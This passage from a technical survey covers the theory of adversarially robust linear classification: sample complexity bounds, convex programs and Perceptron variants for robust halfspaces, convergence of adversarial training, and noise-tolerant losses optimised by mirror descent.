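A narrow buffer requires a lot of data. Ignoring constants, the ℓ2 bound is smaller than the dimension bound only when d exceeds 2/(ν²γ²). For γ = 0.1 and ν = 0.1, this threshold is 20,000 coordinates. Raising ν to 0.5 lowers it to 800, but the guarantee then covers only half the radius. For ℓ∞ shifts with γ = ν = 0.1, the threshold is about 117,000 coordinates.

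Many margin bounds use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random labels. It is the agreement between random signs on the m training points and the scores of the best-matching classifier in the class, averaged over all choices of signs. An ℓ∞ adversary lowers every score by γ‖w‖₁, which adds a term of at most γ · max‖w‖₁/√m to the complexity. For a learner that limits only ‖w‖₂, this term contains the factor of √d mentioned earlier, because ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d · ‖w‖₂.

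Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett prove in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) that this dependence on dimension is unavoidable for ℓ∞ shifts unless the ℓ1 norm of w is bounded. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to all ℓp shifts and shows exactly when the extra dimension term appears. Diakonikolas and colleagues limit the dual norm of w, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ shifts, so their bound contains log d rather than √d.

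The Rademacher complexity gives only an upper bound on the gap between training and test error, so an unavoidable term in it does not prove that robust learning needs more examples. Proving that requires a lower bound that holds for every learner.

### Why robustness can still require more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove such a lower bound, which at first seems to contradict the unchanged VC dimension. They study a distribution with two overlapping clouds of points. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The unknown vector θ has length √d, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

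Without an adversary, a single example (x, y) is enough to learn a halfspace, w = yx, that has an error of at most 1% with high probability, even though the noise in each coordinate may be much larger than the signal. Against ℓ∞ shifts of size γ, one example is still enough for γ up to ¼·d^(−1/4). For larger γ, up to ¼, the average of yx over order γ²√d examples gives a robust error of at most 1%. This number of examples is close to the minimum, because any learner with fewer than order γ²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than always answering +1.

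The averaged halfspace shows where √d comes from. A typical point scores about d before any shift, and the adversary can lower the score by γ‖w‖₁. With n examples, each weight contains noise of size σ/√n, so ‖w‖₁ is roughly d(1 + σ/√n). For small γ, the score stays positive if γσ/√n is below about 1, so n must be at least of order γ²σ². At the largest allowed σ, this is γ²√d. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) obtain the √d from essentially the same comparison.

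If d = 10,000, σ = 5, γ = 0.25 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1, a classifier learned from one example has an ordinary error below 0.01% but a robust error of about 50%. The robust error is this high because the adversary can lower the score by about 10,200, which is more than the average score of 10,000. With four examples, the adversary can lower the score by at most about 5,400, and the robust error falls below 0.1%.

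The lower bound holds for any learner because the adversary can hide what the learner has learned from the training examples. Schmidt and colleagues draw θ from a Gaussian distribution. Given the training examples, new positive and negative points then follow Gaussians with the same spread, centred at some vector z and at −z. If no coordinate of z is larger than γ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from the positive points and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any learner's classifier mislabels half of the new points on average, even though the adversary uses only one shift per class.

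This proof is informative only in very high dimensions. For σ = 0.5·d^(1/4) and γ = 0.25, it starts to rule out learning from a single example at about three million dimensions. The 50% error in the example above is a weaker result because it applies to one particular learner.

The two results are compatible because an adversary can make an easy distribution harder without making the hardest ones any worse. The VC dimension determines how many examples are enough for every distribution, and this worst-case number is proportional to d with or without an adversary. For the Gaussian, an easy distribution, an adversary raises the number needed from one to about √d, which is still well below d.

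Restricting the learner to halfspaces can also account for some of the extra data needed. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. A learner restricted to halfspaces again needs about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, when γ is of order d^(−1/4). But one example is enough if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1, because rounding undoes any ℓ∞ shift smaller than 1. In 2018 they saw the same effect with neural networks on the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST, where rounding the pixels reduced the data needed. Rounding made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

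### Well-separated classes

The gap can also appear when the labels are clean and the two clouds do not overlap, as Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) show in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*. They consider distributions for which some halfspace has robust risk zero at radius γ, and the ℓ2 distance between the data and the hyperplane is at least a fixed fraction of the data's diameter. Without an adversary, the halfspace with the largest ℓ2 margin has an expected error of order 1/m after m examples, whatever the dimension d. With an adversary, every learner has an expected robust risk of at least order d/m on some distribution of this kind. The result holds for ℓp shifts with any p above 1, including ℓ∞.

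For the hard distributions, only one hyperplane is perfectly robust at radius γ. To locate it, the learner must see points close to the edges of both classes, and the number of points needed grows with d. An ordinary learner can use any hyperplane between the classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the VC dimension alone also gives the lower bound of d/m, but that argument does not show that the distribution would have been easy without an adversary.

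A hyperplane may still separate the classes with an ℓ2 distance of s to spare after every data point is enlarged to its full ball of radius γ. In that case, a Perceptron trained on worst-case shifted examples has an expected robust risk of order Δ²/(s²m), where Δ is the ℓ2 diameter of the enlarged data. Like the relaxed radius, this slack gives the learner some room for error in placing the hyperplane.

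For ℓ∞ shifts, this bound can depend on the dimension d through Δ, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it dimension-independent. An ℓ∞ ball of radius γ has ℓ2 diameter 2γ√d, so for 784 pixels and γ = s = 0.1, Δ is at least 5.6 and Δ²/s² is at least 3,136, which is larger than d itself. ℓ2 shifts do not introduce this dependence on d.

### Checking a finished classifier

All these numbers are for planning, and most are very pessimistic. Once the learner has produced a halfspace, a much smaller set of fresh examples can measure its robust risk directly:

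1. Set aside N labelled examples before training, and do not use them to choose w, b or any setting of the algorithm.
2. Compute the margin y(w·x + b)/‖w‖\* of each one.
3. Count the share with a margin of at most γ.
4. Add √(ln(1/α)/(2N)), where α is the accepted probability that the result is too low.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true robust risk is at most this sum with probability at least 1 − α. For N = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. If 430 of the 10,000 points have a margin of at most γ, the measured share is 4.3%, and the robust risk is at most 5.5% with 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on the dimension, because the test concerns one fixed halfspace rather than all halfspaces at once. It also does not depend on which algorithm produced the halfspace or whether that algorithm has a proven guarantee.

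An exact binomial bound is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when errors are rare. For 430 errors in 10,000 points, it gives just under 4.7%. For no errors, it gives 0.03%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.2%.

Comparing several candidates on the same held-out set weakens the guarantee, since the best one may have scored well by chance. Dividing α by the number of candidates corrects for this, and with 20 candidates the added term rises from 1.2 to 1.7 points. Testing many radii for one halfspace needs no correction, because the 1.2-point term holds for all radii at once by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The user can therefore look at the whole curve of robust error against radius before choosing a γ to report.

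If the held-out labels contain random errors, the measured risk includes them. If the flip rate η is known to be 20% and the upper bound on the robust risk is 24.2%, the formula for the target η + ε gives a limit of (0.242 − 0.2)/0.6 = 7% on the share of points where the adversary can make the halfspace disagree with the true label.

With arbitrary label errors, the user can confirm on a held-out set that the robust risk is at most 24.2%, but cannot tell whether a better halfspace exists. That would require estimating OPT, which means solving the hard computational problem that the learner is designed to avoid.

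## Clean labels: finding a robust halfspace by convex optimisation

When the labels are clean, at least one halfspace gives every training point a margin above γ. The learner can find one quickly because the halfspaces that meet this condition form a convex set.

### From margins to constraints

Suppose (w, b) and (w′, b′) are both robustly correct on the whole training set. Then y(w·z + b) and y(w′·z + b′) are positive for every training point (x, y) and every z in U(x). A weighted average of two positive numbers is positive, so any weighted average of the two halfspaces is also robustly correct. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of U(x), so Montasser and colleagues use it for perturbation sets in general.

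For a norm ball, the condition at a training point is y(w·x + b) > γ‖w‖\*. Solvers cannot handle strict inequalities, but multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no label and no margin. The learner can therefore ask for a gap of at least 1:

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 + γ‖w‖\* for every training point i.

Every norm is a convex function, so each of these constraints defines a convex set of pairs (w, b). How to write them for a solver depends on the norm:

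- **ℓ∞ shifts.** The dual norm is ‖w‖₁, and absolute values are not linear. The usual trick is to write w = w⁺ − w⁻, where both vectors have no negative entries, and to replace ‖w‖₁ with the sum of all entries of w⁺ and w⁻. If both entries for a coordinate are positive, the sum overstates the norm, but this only makes the constraints stricter. The result is a linear program with 2d + 1 variables and one constraint per training point, plus the sign constraints.
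- **ℓ1 shifts.** The dual norm is the largest absolute weight. One new variable t with −t ≤ wⱼ ≤ t for every coordinate j takes its place, which gives a linear program with d + 2 variables.
- **ℓ2 shifts.** Here t has to satisfy ‖w‖₂ ≤ t. This is a second-order cone constraint, which interior-point solvers handle in polynomial time. The exact answer can involve square roots, so the solver returns an approximation, but any halfspace whose computed margins all exceed γ will do.

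For 784 pixels and 10,000 images, the ℓ∞ program has 1,569 variables and 10,000 margin constraints, which is a routine size for a linear programming solver.

### One solution for every radius

The learner does not even need to know γ. It can look for the largest possible margin instead:

maximise s subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ s for every i, and ‖w‖\* ≤ 1.

Let r be the maximum value of s. If r is positive, the best w has dual norm exactly 1, since otherwise scaling it up would raise s. Every training point then has a margin of at least r, so this halfspace is robustly correct at every radius below r, while no halfspace is robustly correct at radius r or above. Solving the program once therefore gives both the range of radii at which the data are robustly separable and a single halfspace that works for all of them.

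Dividing w and b by s turns the problem into minimising ‖w‖\* subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1. For ℓ2 shifts, this is the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard method from the 1990s, so training one on separable data already gives the most robust halfspace.

The penalised support vector machines studied by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor are closely related to this program and also tolerate some violated constraints. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor used the link between these machines and robust optimisation to rederive the standard bounds on test error. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) point out that the penalised problem always has a finite solution, whereas a robust loss without a penalty has no finite minimiser as long as γ is below r, because the loss keeps falling as w grows.

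### A worked example

Take four points in the plane: (3, 1) and (2, 5) with label +1, and (0, 0) and (−1, 2) with label −1. For ℓ∞ shifts, the program is to maximise s subject to

- 3(w₁⁺ − w₁⁻) + (w₂⁺ − w₂⁻) + b ≥ s, from (3, 1)
- 2(w₁⁺ − w₁⁻) + 5(w₂⁺ − w₂⁻) + b ≥ s, from (2, 5)
- −b ≥ s, from (0, 0)
- (w₁⁺ − w₁⁻) − 2(w₂⁺ − w₂⁻) − b ≥ s, from (−1, 2)
- w₁⁺ + w₁⁻ + w₂⁺ + w₂⁻ ≤ 1, with all four of these variables at least 0.

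Adding the third constraint to 0.6 times the first and 0.4 times the second cancels the offset and leaves 2.6(w₁ + w₂) ≥ 2s. Since w₁ + w₂ is at most 1, s is at most 1.3. The halfspace w = (0.8, 0.2), b = −1.3 reaches this limit, with a margin of exactly 1.3 on the first three points and 1.7 on the fourth, so r = 1.3.

The multipliers 0.6, 0.4 and 1 also show what the adversary does at radius 1.3. It moves the positive points to (1.7, −0.3) and (0.7, 3.7), and the negative point (0, 0) to (1.3, 1.3). The average of the two shifted positive points, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, is also (1.3, 1.3). Any halfspace that labels both shifted positive points +1 must also label their average +1, so it mislabels the shifted negative point. Solvers return such multipliers along with the solution, and anyone can check them by hand.

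On the same points, the ℓ2 program gives w in the direction (3, 1) with a margin of 1.58, and the ℓ1 program gives (2, 1) with a margin of 1.75.

### The guarantee at the full radius

Together with the sample bound for clean labels, the program gives a complete learning algorithm. The learner draws m examples, solves the program for its norm, and returns the halfspace. The proof takes three steps:

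1. Some halfspace h\* has robust risk zero at radius γ. With probability 1, every training point then has a margin above γ under h\*, so r > γ.
2. The returned halfspace therefore makes no robust errors on the sample.
3. For large enough m, with probability at least 1 − δ, no halfspace without robust errors on the sample has a robust risk above ε.

So R_U(ĥ) ≤ ε at the full radius γ. The learner is proper and runs in time polynomial in m, d and the bit length, with no loss of radius or accuracy.

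Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, proved this result for ℓ∞ shifts. Their program gives each training point its own variable rᵢ, requires the score (times the label) to exceed rᵢ, and requires rᵢ to be at least the largest drop that any shift can cause. The ellipsoid method generates a candidate halfspace, and a linear-time routine computes the worst shift of each point. If a shift violates a constraint, the routine returns the corresponding linear inequality, which the ellipsoid method uses to generate the next candidate. For a halfspace, the largest drop is always γ‖w‖₁, so the linear program above, which uses this formula directly, is equivalent and simpler. The ellipsoid approach is useful for classifiers with a quadratic surface, where no such formula exists.

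Awasthi and colleagues require on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples because they use the bound for arbitrary labels, but the smaller bound for clean labels is enough.

The bound assumes that γ was fixed in advance, so it does not directly apply if the user chooses γ after seeing r. A robust error at any radius γ means that w·(yx) + by ≤ c, with c = γ‖w‖\*. If c can be any number, this condition defines a halfspace in the d + 1 coordinates of (yx, y), so the VC dimension is at most d + 2. Allowing all radii at once therefore adds at most one to the VC dimension, which means about 1% more examples for d = 100. The user still has to pick a γ strictly below r, since some training points have a margin of exactly r.

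### A Perceptron that insists on a margin

A learner can also do without a solver. Rosenblatt's Perceptron goes through the examples and adds yx to w whenever w mislabels x. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* adapts it to ℓ2 shifts. The new version updates whenever the margin is at most γ, and it uses the worst shifted point instead of x:

if y(w·x) ≤ γ‖w‖₂, replace w with w + yx − γw/‖w‖₂.

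It starts at w = 0, where the last term counts as zero. For now, let b = 0 and let every input have length at most 1. Let u be the best halfspace, with ‖u‖₂ = 1 and margin r > γ. Two quantities bound the number of updates T:

- **Progress towards u.** Each update raises u·w by y(u·x) − γ(u·w)/‖w‖₂. The first term is at least r and the second is at most γ, so u·w is at least T(r − γ) after T updates.
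- **Growth of w.** Each update changes ‖w‖₂² by 2(y(w·x) − γ‖w‖₂) plus the squared length of the added vector. The first part is zero or negative, because otherwise the algorithm would not have updated. The added vector has length at most 1 + γ. So ‖w‖₂ is at most √T(1 + γ).

Since u·w cannot exceed ‖w‖₂, we get T(r − γ) ≤ √T(1 + γ), and therefore

T ≤ ((1 + γ)/(r − γ))².

When the updates stop, every training point has a margin above γ. With r = 0.1, the bound is 100 updates for γ = 0, 441 for γ = 0.05, and 11,881 for γ = 0.09. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension or the number of examples, although finding the next point to update on may take a full pass through the data. Including an offset b, which the algorithm updates by adding y, at most quadruples the bound.

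The Perceptron is a good choice if γ is well below r. If γ is very close to r, the convex program is better because its running time depends on the number of digits in the data, not on 1/(r − γ).

#### Other norms

The same proof works for ℓ∞ shifts if the update subtracts γ·sign(w) and the test uses ‖w‖₁. Suppose that every coordinate of x lies between −1 and 1, and scale u so that ‖u‖₁ = 1. The added vector can then have Euclidean length √d(1 + γ), and the bound becomes

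T ≤ d‖u‖₂² · ((1 + γ)/(r − γ))².

The factor d‖u‖₂² is 1 if u spreads its weight evenly over all coordinates, but d if it uses only one.

For sparse halfspaces, a different update avoids the factor of d. The p-norm Perceptron keeps the running sum θ of all added vectors but predicts with the weights

wⱼ = sign(θⱼ)·|θⱼ|^(p−1) / ‖θ‖_p^(p−2),

which exaggerate the large entries of θ. For ℓp shifts with p at least 2 and inputs of ℓp norm at most 1, only the second half of the proof changes. Each update now raises ‖θ‖_p² by at most (p − 1)(1 + γ)², so the bound is (p − 1)((1 + γ)/(r − γ))². For ℓ∞ shifts one can set p = 2 ln d, and the factor in front becomes e(2 ln d − 1). With 784 pixels this is about 34, against 784 for the ordinary update when the best halfspace uses a single pixel. The ordinary update has the smaller bound once the best halfspace spreads its weight evenly over more than about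 23 pixels.

For ℓ1 shifts and inputs with ℓ1 norm at most 1, the ordinary update has a factor of up to d, because a vector u whose largest weight is 1 can have Euclidean length √d.

### Adversarial training

Practitioners make neural networks more robust by adversarial training, which alternates between finding the worst shift of each training point for the current weights w and taking a gradient step on the loss at the shifted points. The gradient step treats the shifts as fixed, although they depend on w.

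For halfspaces, ignoring this dependence does no harm. As with the logistic loss earlier, the worst case of any loss f(−y(w·x)) with f increasing and convex is f(−y(w·x) + γ‖w‖\*), which is convex in w. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the loss at the worst shifted point is a gradient of this worst-case loss (or a subgradient where the dual norm has a kink). So adversarial training of a halfspace is gradient descent on a convex function.

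The gradient step is essential. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* also considers a learner that collects all shifted points found so far and picks any halfspace that separates them. Even with only two training points in d dimensions, an unlucky choice of separators can keep this learner's margin small for a number of rounds exponential in d. The ellipsoid method also uses one violated constraint at a time, but it avoids this problem because it always tests the centre of the remaining region.

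#### Speed on separable data

The paper proves that adversarial training with logistic loss and ℓ2 shifts needs only polynomially many steps if γ < r. The worst-case loss is not differentiable at w = 0, and the general theory for such functions guarantees only an error of order 1/√t after t steps. Here the loss falls faster, at a rate of order ln²t/t, because the first step moves w away from zero and later steps never bring it back.

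Once the average worst-case loss over the n training points is at most ln 2/n, every point has a margin of at least γ, because a single point with a smaller margin would have a loss above ln 2 and push the average above ln 2/n. The paper gives the number of steps as roughly n/(r − γ)² for a fixed step size, but the largest step size the theorem allows shrinks in proportion to r − γ, which makes the number closer to n/(r − γ)³. A version that uses one random training point per step also needs only polynomially many steps, with high probability.

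Ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially longer than adversarial training. In one example, the only training point is (1, 0) with label +1, so r = 1, and training starts at w = (0, 5) with step size 1. Under ordinary gradient descent, the gradient always points along (1, 0), so the second weight stays at 5. The first weight grows only like ln t, because the gradient shrinks as the score rises. A margin of 0.9 requires a first weight of 10.3, which takes about 30,000 steps. Adversarial training with γ = 0.9 and the same start and step size reaches that margin in 7 steps, because the norm term in its loss shrinks the useless second weight from 5 to 1.3.

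The paper's theorem about this example overstates how many steps ordinary gradient descent needs. For a start at (0, c), the theorem's lower bound for reaching margin γ is exp(c/(1 − γ)) steps, which would be about 5 × 10²¹ here. The correct number is close to exp(cγ/√(1 − γ²)), which is still exponential in c and still grows very fast as γ approaches 1.

The paper also compares both methods on the Iris flower data, where two species are separable with r ≈ 1.22. Adversarial training with γ between 0.25 and 0.75 quickly reached a margin of γ and then slowed. This suggests setting γ to the radius one needs, or slightly above it.

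#### Is the exponential advantage real?

Li and colleagues study how fast the direction of w approaches that of the most robust halfspace. For ℓ2 shifts they prove an error of order 1/√T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for ordinary gradient descent. They call this exponentially faster, but the theorem requires γ to approach r as T grows, with r − γ of order √(log T/T), and a learner does not know r in advance. For a fixed γ, their proof gives a rate of order (r − γ)/log T, which improves on ordinary training only by a constant factor. For other norms they prove a rate of 1/log T towards a halfspace that depends on γ. This halfspace has a margin of at least γ in the adversary's norm, which is enough for the learning guarantee (apart from ties).

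Later work found that most of the gap comes from the step size. As the loss falls, its gradient shrinks, so with a constant step size each update changes w less. Dividing the step size by the current loss corrects for this. In the example above, with the exponential loss exp(−y(w·x)), every such step adds (1, 0) to w, so gradient descent without an adversary reaches a margin of 0.9 in 11 steps instead of 30,000.

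Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) study such steps in general in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*. After T iterations on n training points, ordinary gradient descent with these steps comes within order (log n)/T of the largest ℓ2 margin, and momentum improves this to (log n)/T². They prove the same two rates for adversarial training with ℓp shifts when 1 < p ≤ 2. For larger finite p, their best rate is (log n)/T. So on separable data, adversarial training is no slower than ordinary training, but it has no proven speed advantage over a well-tuned ordinary method.

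Wang and colleagues also use mirror descent to seek the largest margin directly for ℓp shifts with finite p ≥ 2. The method takes gradient steps in θ and converts the result to weights by the same formula as the p-norm Perceptron. For a fixed r, the margin falls short of r by order (p − 1)·log n·log T/T. Like the convex program, the method doesn't require knowing γ.

### Dedicated solvers

The kinks in the dual norm slow down gradient methods. For ℓ∞ shifts they are everywhere that a weight is zero, and good solutions often have many zero weights. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, remove the kinks from the loss by adding one variable t:

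minimise the average of f(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + t) subject to t ≥ γ‖w‖\*.

The loss increases with t, so an optimal solution has t = γ‖w‖\*, and the two problems are equivalent. The new objective is smooth, and the kinks are now in the constraint. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves (w, t) to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For ℓ2 shifts, a formula gives this point in time proportional to d. For ℓ∞ shifts, the algorithm moves every weight towards zero by the same amount γλ, stopping at zero, and raises t by λ. The right λ satisfies

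γ · Σⱼ max(|wⱼ| − γλ, 0) = t + λ,

and sorting the weights finds it in time of order d log d. (The printed version of this equation lacks the factor γ on the left.)

In the general theory, ordinary adversarial training has an error of order 1/√k after k steps. The smooth version reduces this to 1/k, and to 1/k² with momentum. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.0001 takes 100 million steps at the first rate, 10,000 at the second and 100 at the third. The dedicated solvers also converged faster in tests on the MNIST digits with ℓ∞ shifts of 0.01. For large training sets, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a variant that uses one random example per step and corrects for the resulting noise.

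These rates assume that the loss has a minimiser, but it has none when γ < r. However, a loss of ln 2/n is enough for the learner, and the most robust halfspace achieves half that loss when its weights are scaled to a size of about ln(3n)/(r − γ). With this halfspace in place of the minimiser, the standard analysis of the momentum method gives a bound of order √n·ln n/(r − γ) steps. This bound grows more slowly as γ approaches r than the Perceptron's 1/(r − γ)², but each step uses the whole training set.

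For regression, the same group uses a different algorithm. On genome data from 504 lines of wheat, it finished in under five minutes, while the general-purpose package CVXPY had not finished after a day. A general solver is therefore likely to be too slow when there are very many coordinates, even though the running time is polynomial.

### What happens when no robust halfspace exists

If γ is at or above r, the program with a fixed γ is infeasible, and the solver reports this. A single wrong label can make the program infeasible. For example, if we add the point (2.5, 3) with label −1 to the four points in the worked example, the program becomes infeasible at every radius, including zero. The new point lies halfway between the positive points (3, 1) and (2, 5), so every halfspace that labels those two correctly gets the new point wrong. We can tell from the solver's multipliers that these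 three points conflict, but not which label is wrong.

A wrong label can also go unnoticed. Flipping the label of (−1, 2) to +1 in the original example leaves the data separable, but r falls from 1.3 to 0.7 and the best halfspace changes from w = (0.8, 0.2) to w = (0.2, 0.8). The program is now infeasible for γ = 1, but for γ = 0.5 it returns a halfspace that is robustly correct on all four given labels and misclassifies (−1, 2), a mistake that only fresh test data would reveal.

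The iterative methods show failure less clearly. The Perceptron never stops updating. If the number of updates exceeds ((1 + γ)/(r₀ − γ))² for some r₀ above γ, then no halfspace with b = 0 has a margin of r₀ or more, though one may have a slightly smaller margin. In adversarial training, the weights stop growing and the loss settles above zero. For the exponential loss, Li and colleagues prove that the minimiser is finite and unique when γ > r, and that it also solves an ordinary training problem with a penalty on the dual norm. If γ is at least the norm of the average of yx over the training set, the minimiser is w = 0, which does not define a classifier.

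Wrong labels are hard to avoid at the sample sizes the theory requires. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the 46,000 examples from the earlier calculation contain about 46 errors. Deleting points until the program becomes feasible does not reliably fix this, because finding the smallest set to delete is the same problem as finding the halfspace with the fewest robust errors. The convexity argument does not help, because averaging two halfspaces that each make one robust error, on different points, can produce a halfspace that makes both errors.

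## Labels flipped at random or at bounded rates

Suppose a halfspace with weights u gives every point a margin above γ, and each label then flips independently with probability η = 0.2. About 200 of 1,000 training labels will be wrong, and even one wrong label can make the convex program used for clean labels infeasible.

In what follows, b = 0, every input has ℓp norm at most 1, and u has dual norm 1. To allow a nonzero offset b, the learner can restrict b to between −1 and 1 separately from w. For ℓ2 shifts, this at most quadruples the number of examples needed.

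### How the hinge loss misleads

The usual remedy for an infeasible program is to allow violations but penalise them. The learner minimises the average hinge loss max(0, 1 − s/γ) over all w with ‖w‖\* ≤ 1, where s = y(w·x). This works when there are no label errors, but label errors can make the learner choose a bad halfspace even with unlimited data.

Minimizing the hinge loss can fail when labels are flipped at random, even if some halfspace classifies every point robustly. In one example, a quarter of the points lie at (1, 0), a quarter at (0.1, 0.5) and half at (0.1, −0.1). Every true label is +1, but each is flipped with probability η = 0.2. The halfspace w = (1, 0) classifies every point correctly under any ℓ2 shift shorter than γ = 0.1. With the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/γ), its average loss is 0.85. The lowest possible average is 0.724, at w = (0.1, 0.18), but this w gives the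 points at (0.1, −0.1) a score of −0.008 and so mislabels half the data.

The good halfspace has a high hinge loss at (1, 0) because its score there is 1. The loss is 0 when the label is correct but 11 when it is flipped, for an average of 2.2. Shrinking the score to 0.1 reduces the average to 0.4, so minimizing the hinge loss favors a smaller score there even when this causes errors elsewhere.

### A loss with two slopes

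Montasser and colleagues fix this by rewarding confident correct answers a little. Their loss is

- φ(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) if s ≤ γ,
- φ(s) = λ(1 − s/γ) if s > γ.

This is the hinge loss when λ = 0, but when λ is positive the loss keeps falling beyond the kink at γ, only more slowly. The construction adapts a loss that Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos used in 2019 for ordinary error and ℓ2 margins, and the idea goes back to Bylander's 1994 work on the Perceptron.

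This works because, when λ = η, the effects of correct and flipped labels cancel on average at points to which w already gives a score above γ on the correct side. In gradient descent, a correct label on such a point pushes w further in the same direction with strength λ/γ, and a flipped label pushes it back with strength (1 − λ)/γ. For λ = η = 0.2, the correct labels contribute 0.8 × 0.2 and the flipped ones 0.2 × 0.8. Points with scores below γ still pull w towards their true labels.

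In the three-point example with λ = 0.2, the average loss is 0.32 for w = (1, 0) and 0.58 for w = (0.1, 0.18), so minimizing this loss now favors the correct halfspace.

Montasser and colleagues set λ slightly above η:

λ = (εγ/2 + η)/(1 + εγ).

### The proof

Let z be the score w·x times the true label of x. The learner sees a correct label with probability 1 − η and a flipped one with probability η, so the expected loss at x is (1 − η)φ(z) + ηφ(−z). Since φ has one kink, this expression has two, at γ and −γ:

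| Score z | Expected loss | For γ = 0.1, η = 0.2, λ = 0.2015 |
|---|---|---|
| above γ | λ + η − 2λη − (λ − η)z/γ | 0.321 − 0.015z |
| between −γ and γ | (1 − λ)(1 − (1 − 2η)z/γ) | 0.799 − 4.79z |
| below −γ | 1 − λ − η + 2λη − (1 − λ − η)z/γ | 0.679 − 5.99z |

The loss is steep until z reaches γ and then almost flat. The proof compares a lower bound for any w with an upper bound for u:

1. **Lower bound.** Extend the formula in the top row to all z. Since z is at most 1, it never falls below λ + η − 2λη − (λ − η)/γ. The true expected loss is never lower than the extended formula, and for z ≤ γ/2 it is higher by at least ½(1 − 2λ)(1 − η). The average loss of w is therefore at least

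   λ + η − 2λη − (λ − η)/γ + ½(1 − 2λ)(1 − η)·Pr[z ≤ γ/2].

2. **Upper bound.** The true halfspace u has z > γ at every point, so its average loss is at most the value at z = γ, which is 2η(1 − λ).

3. **Comparison.** Suppose the average loss of w is at most ε′ above that of u. Combining the two bounds gives

   (1 − η)·Pr[z ≤ γ/2] ≤ (2/(1 − 2λ))·(ε′ + (λ − η)(1/γ − 1)).

4. **Back to the noisy labels.** At radius γ/2, w can fail on an example only if the label has flipped, which has probability η, or if the label is correct and z ≤ γ/2. The robust risk at radius γ/2 is therefore at most η + (1 − η)·Pr[z ≤ γ/2].

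5. **Choice of λ.** Setting ε′ = λ − η simplifies the right-hand side in step 3 to 2(λ − η)/((1 − 2λ)γ). This equals ε exactly when λ has the value given above.

If γ = 0.1, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, then λ = 0.2025/1.005 ≈ 0.2015, and the learner must minimise the loss to within λ − η ≈ 0.0015. The bound in step 3 is 3.35 × 0.0149 = 0.05. The resulting halfspace has robust risk at most 25% at radius 0.05, so the adversary can make it disagree with the true label on at most 0.05/0.6 = 8.3% of points.

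The method requires a very accurate value of η, because an error as small as 0.0015 in λ affects the result. If η is unknown, one can run the algorithm for about 335 values of λ between 0 and ½, spaced 0.0015 apart, and keep the halfspace with the lowest robust error on held-out data.

### Mirror descent

The loss is convex, so stochastic gradient descent can minimise it. At each step, the learner draws one new example, moves w a little against the gradient, and, if w has left the set ‖w‖\* ≤ 1, moves it back to the nearest point in the set. If the learner starts at Euclidean distance D from u and the gradients have Euclidean length at most L, the average of the iterates after T steps has expected excess loss at most DL/√T.

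For ℓ2 shifts, D = 1 and L = (1 − λ)/γ, so the dimension does not appear. For ℓ∞ shifts, every coordinate of x can be as large as 1, so the gradient can be √d times longer, and the number of examples grows by a factor of d.

Mirror descent avoids most of this cost by measuring distance in a way that suits the adversary's norm. It uses a convex function ψ, called the potential, and repeats four steps:

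1. Compute θ = ∇ψ(w), the gradient of the potential at w.
2. Subtract a small multiple of the loss gradient from θ.
3. Find the weights w whose potential gradient ∇ψ(w) equals the new θ.
4. If ‖w‖\* exceeds 1, replace w by the allowed point w′ with the smallest ψ(w′) − ψ(w) − ∇ψ(w)·(w′ − w), which plays the role of squared distance.

For ψ = ½‖w‖₂², θ equals w and the method is ordinary gradient descent. The p-norm Perceptron from the clean case also updates θ and then converts it to weights.

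The potential depends on the norm because it has to curve enough in every direction. If the quantity in step 4 is always at least a fixed multiple of ‖w′ − w‖\*², then only the ℓp norm of the loss gradient matters. That norm is at most (1 − λ)/γ for every p, since the inputs have ℓp norm at most 1.

Montasser and colleagues use ½‖w‖_q² for ℓp shifts with finite p, which multiplies the number of examples by 1/(q − 1). For ℓ∞ shifts, they use the entropy Σwⱼ ln wⱼ, where the factor is of order log d. The entropy requires positive weights, so the learner writes w = w⁺ − w⁻, as in the linear program. Each step multiplies every weight by an exponential of its gradient and rescales the weights. For 784 pixels, the factor is 2 ln(1,568) ≈ 15, compared with 784 for ordinary gradient descent.

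Their lemma allows every q above 1, but the potential ½‖w‖_q² curves enough only for q ≤ 2, or equivalently p ≥ 2. With q = 4 and small t, moving from (1, 0) to (1, t) raises the potential by only about t⁴/4, much less than t². The theorem still holds for p < 2, because ordinary gradient descent works there with d^(1 − 2/q) times as many examples as for ℓ2 shifts. That factor is largest for ℓ1 shifts, where it equals d.

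### The radius and the number of examples

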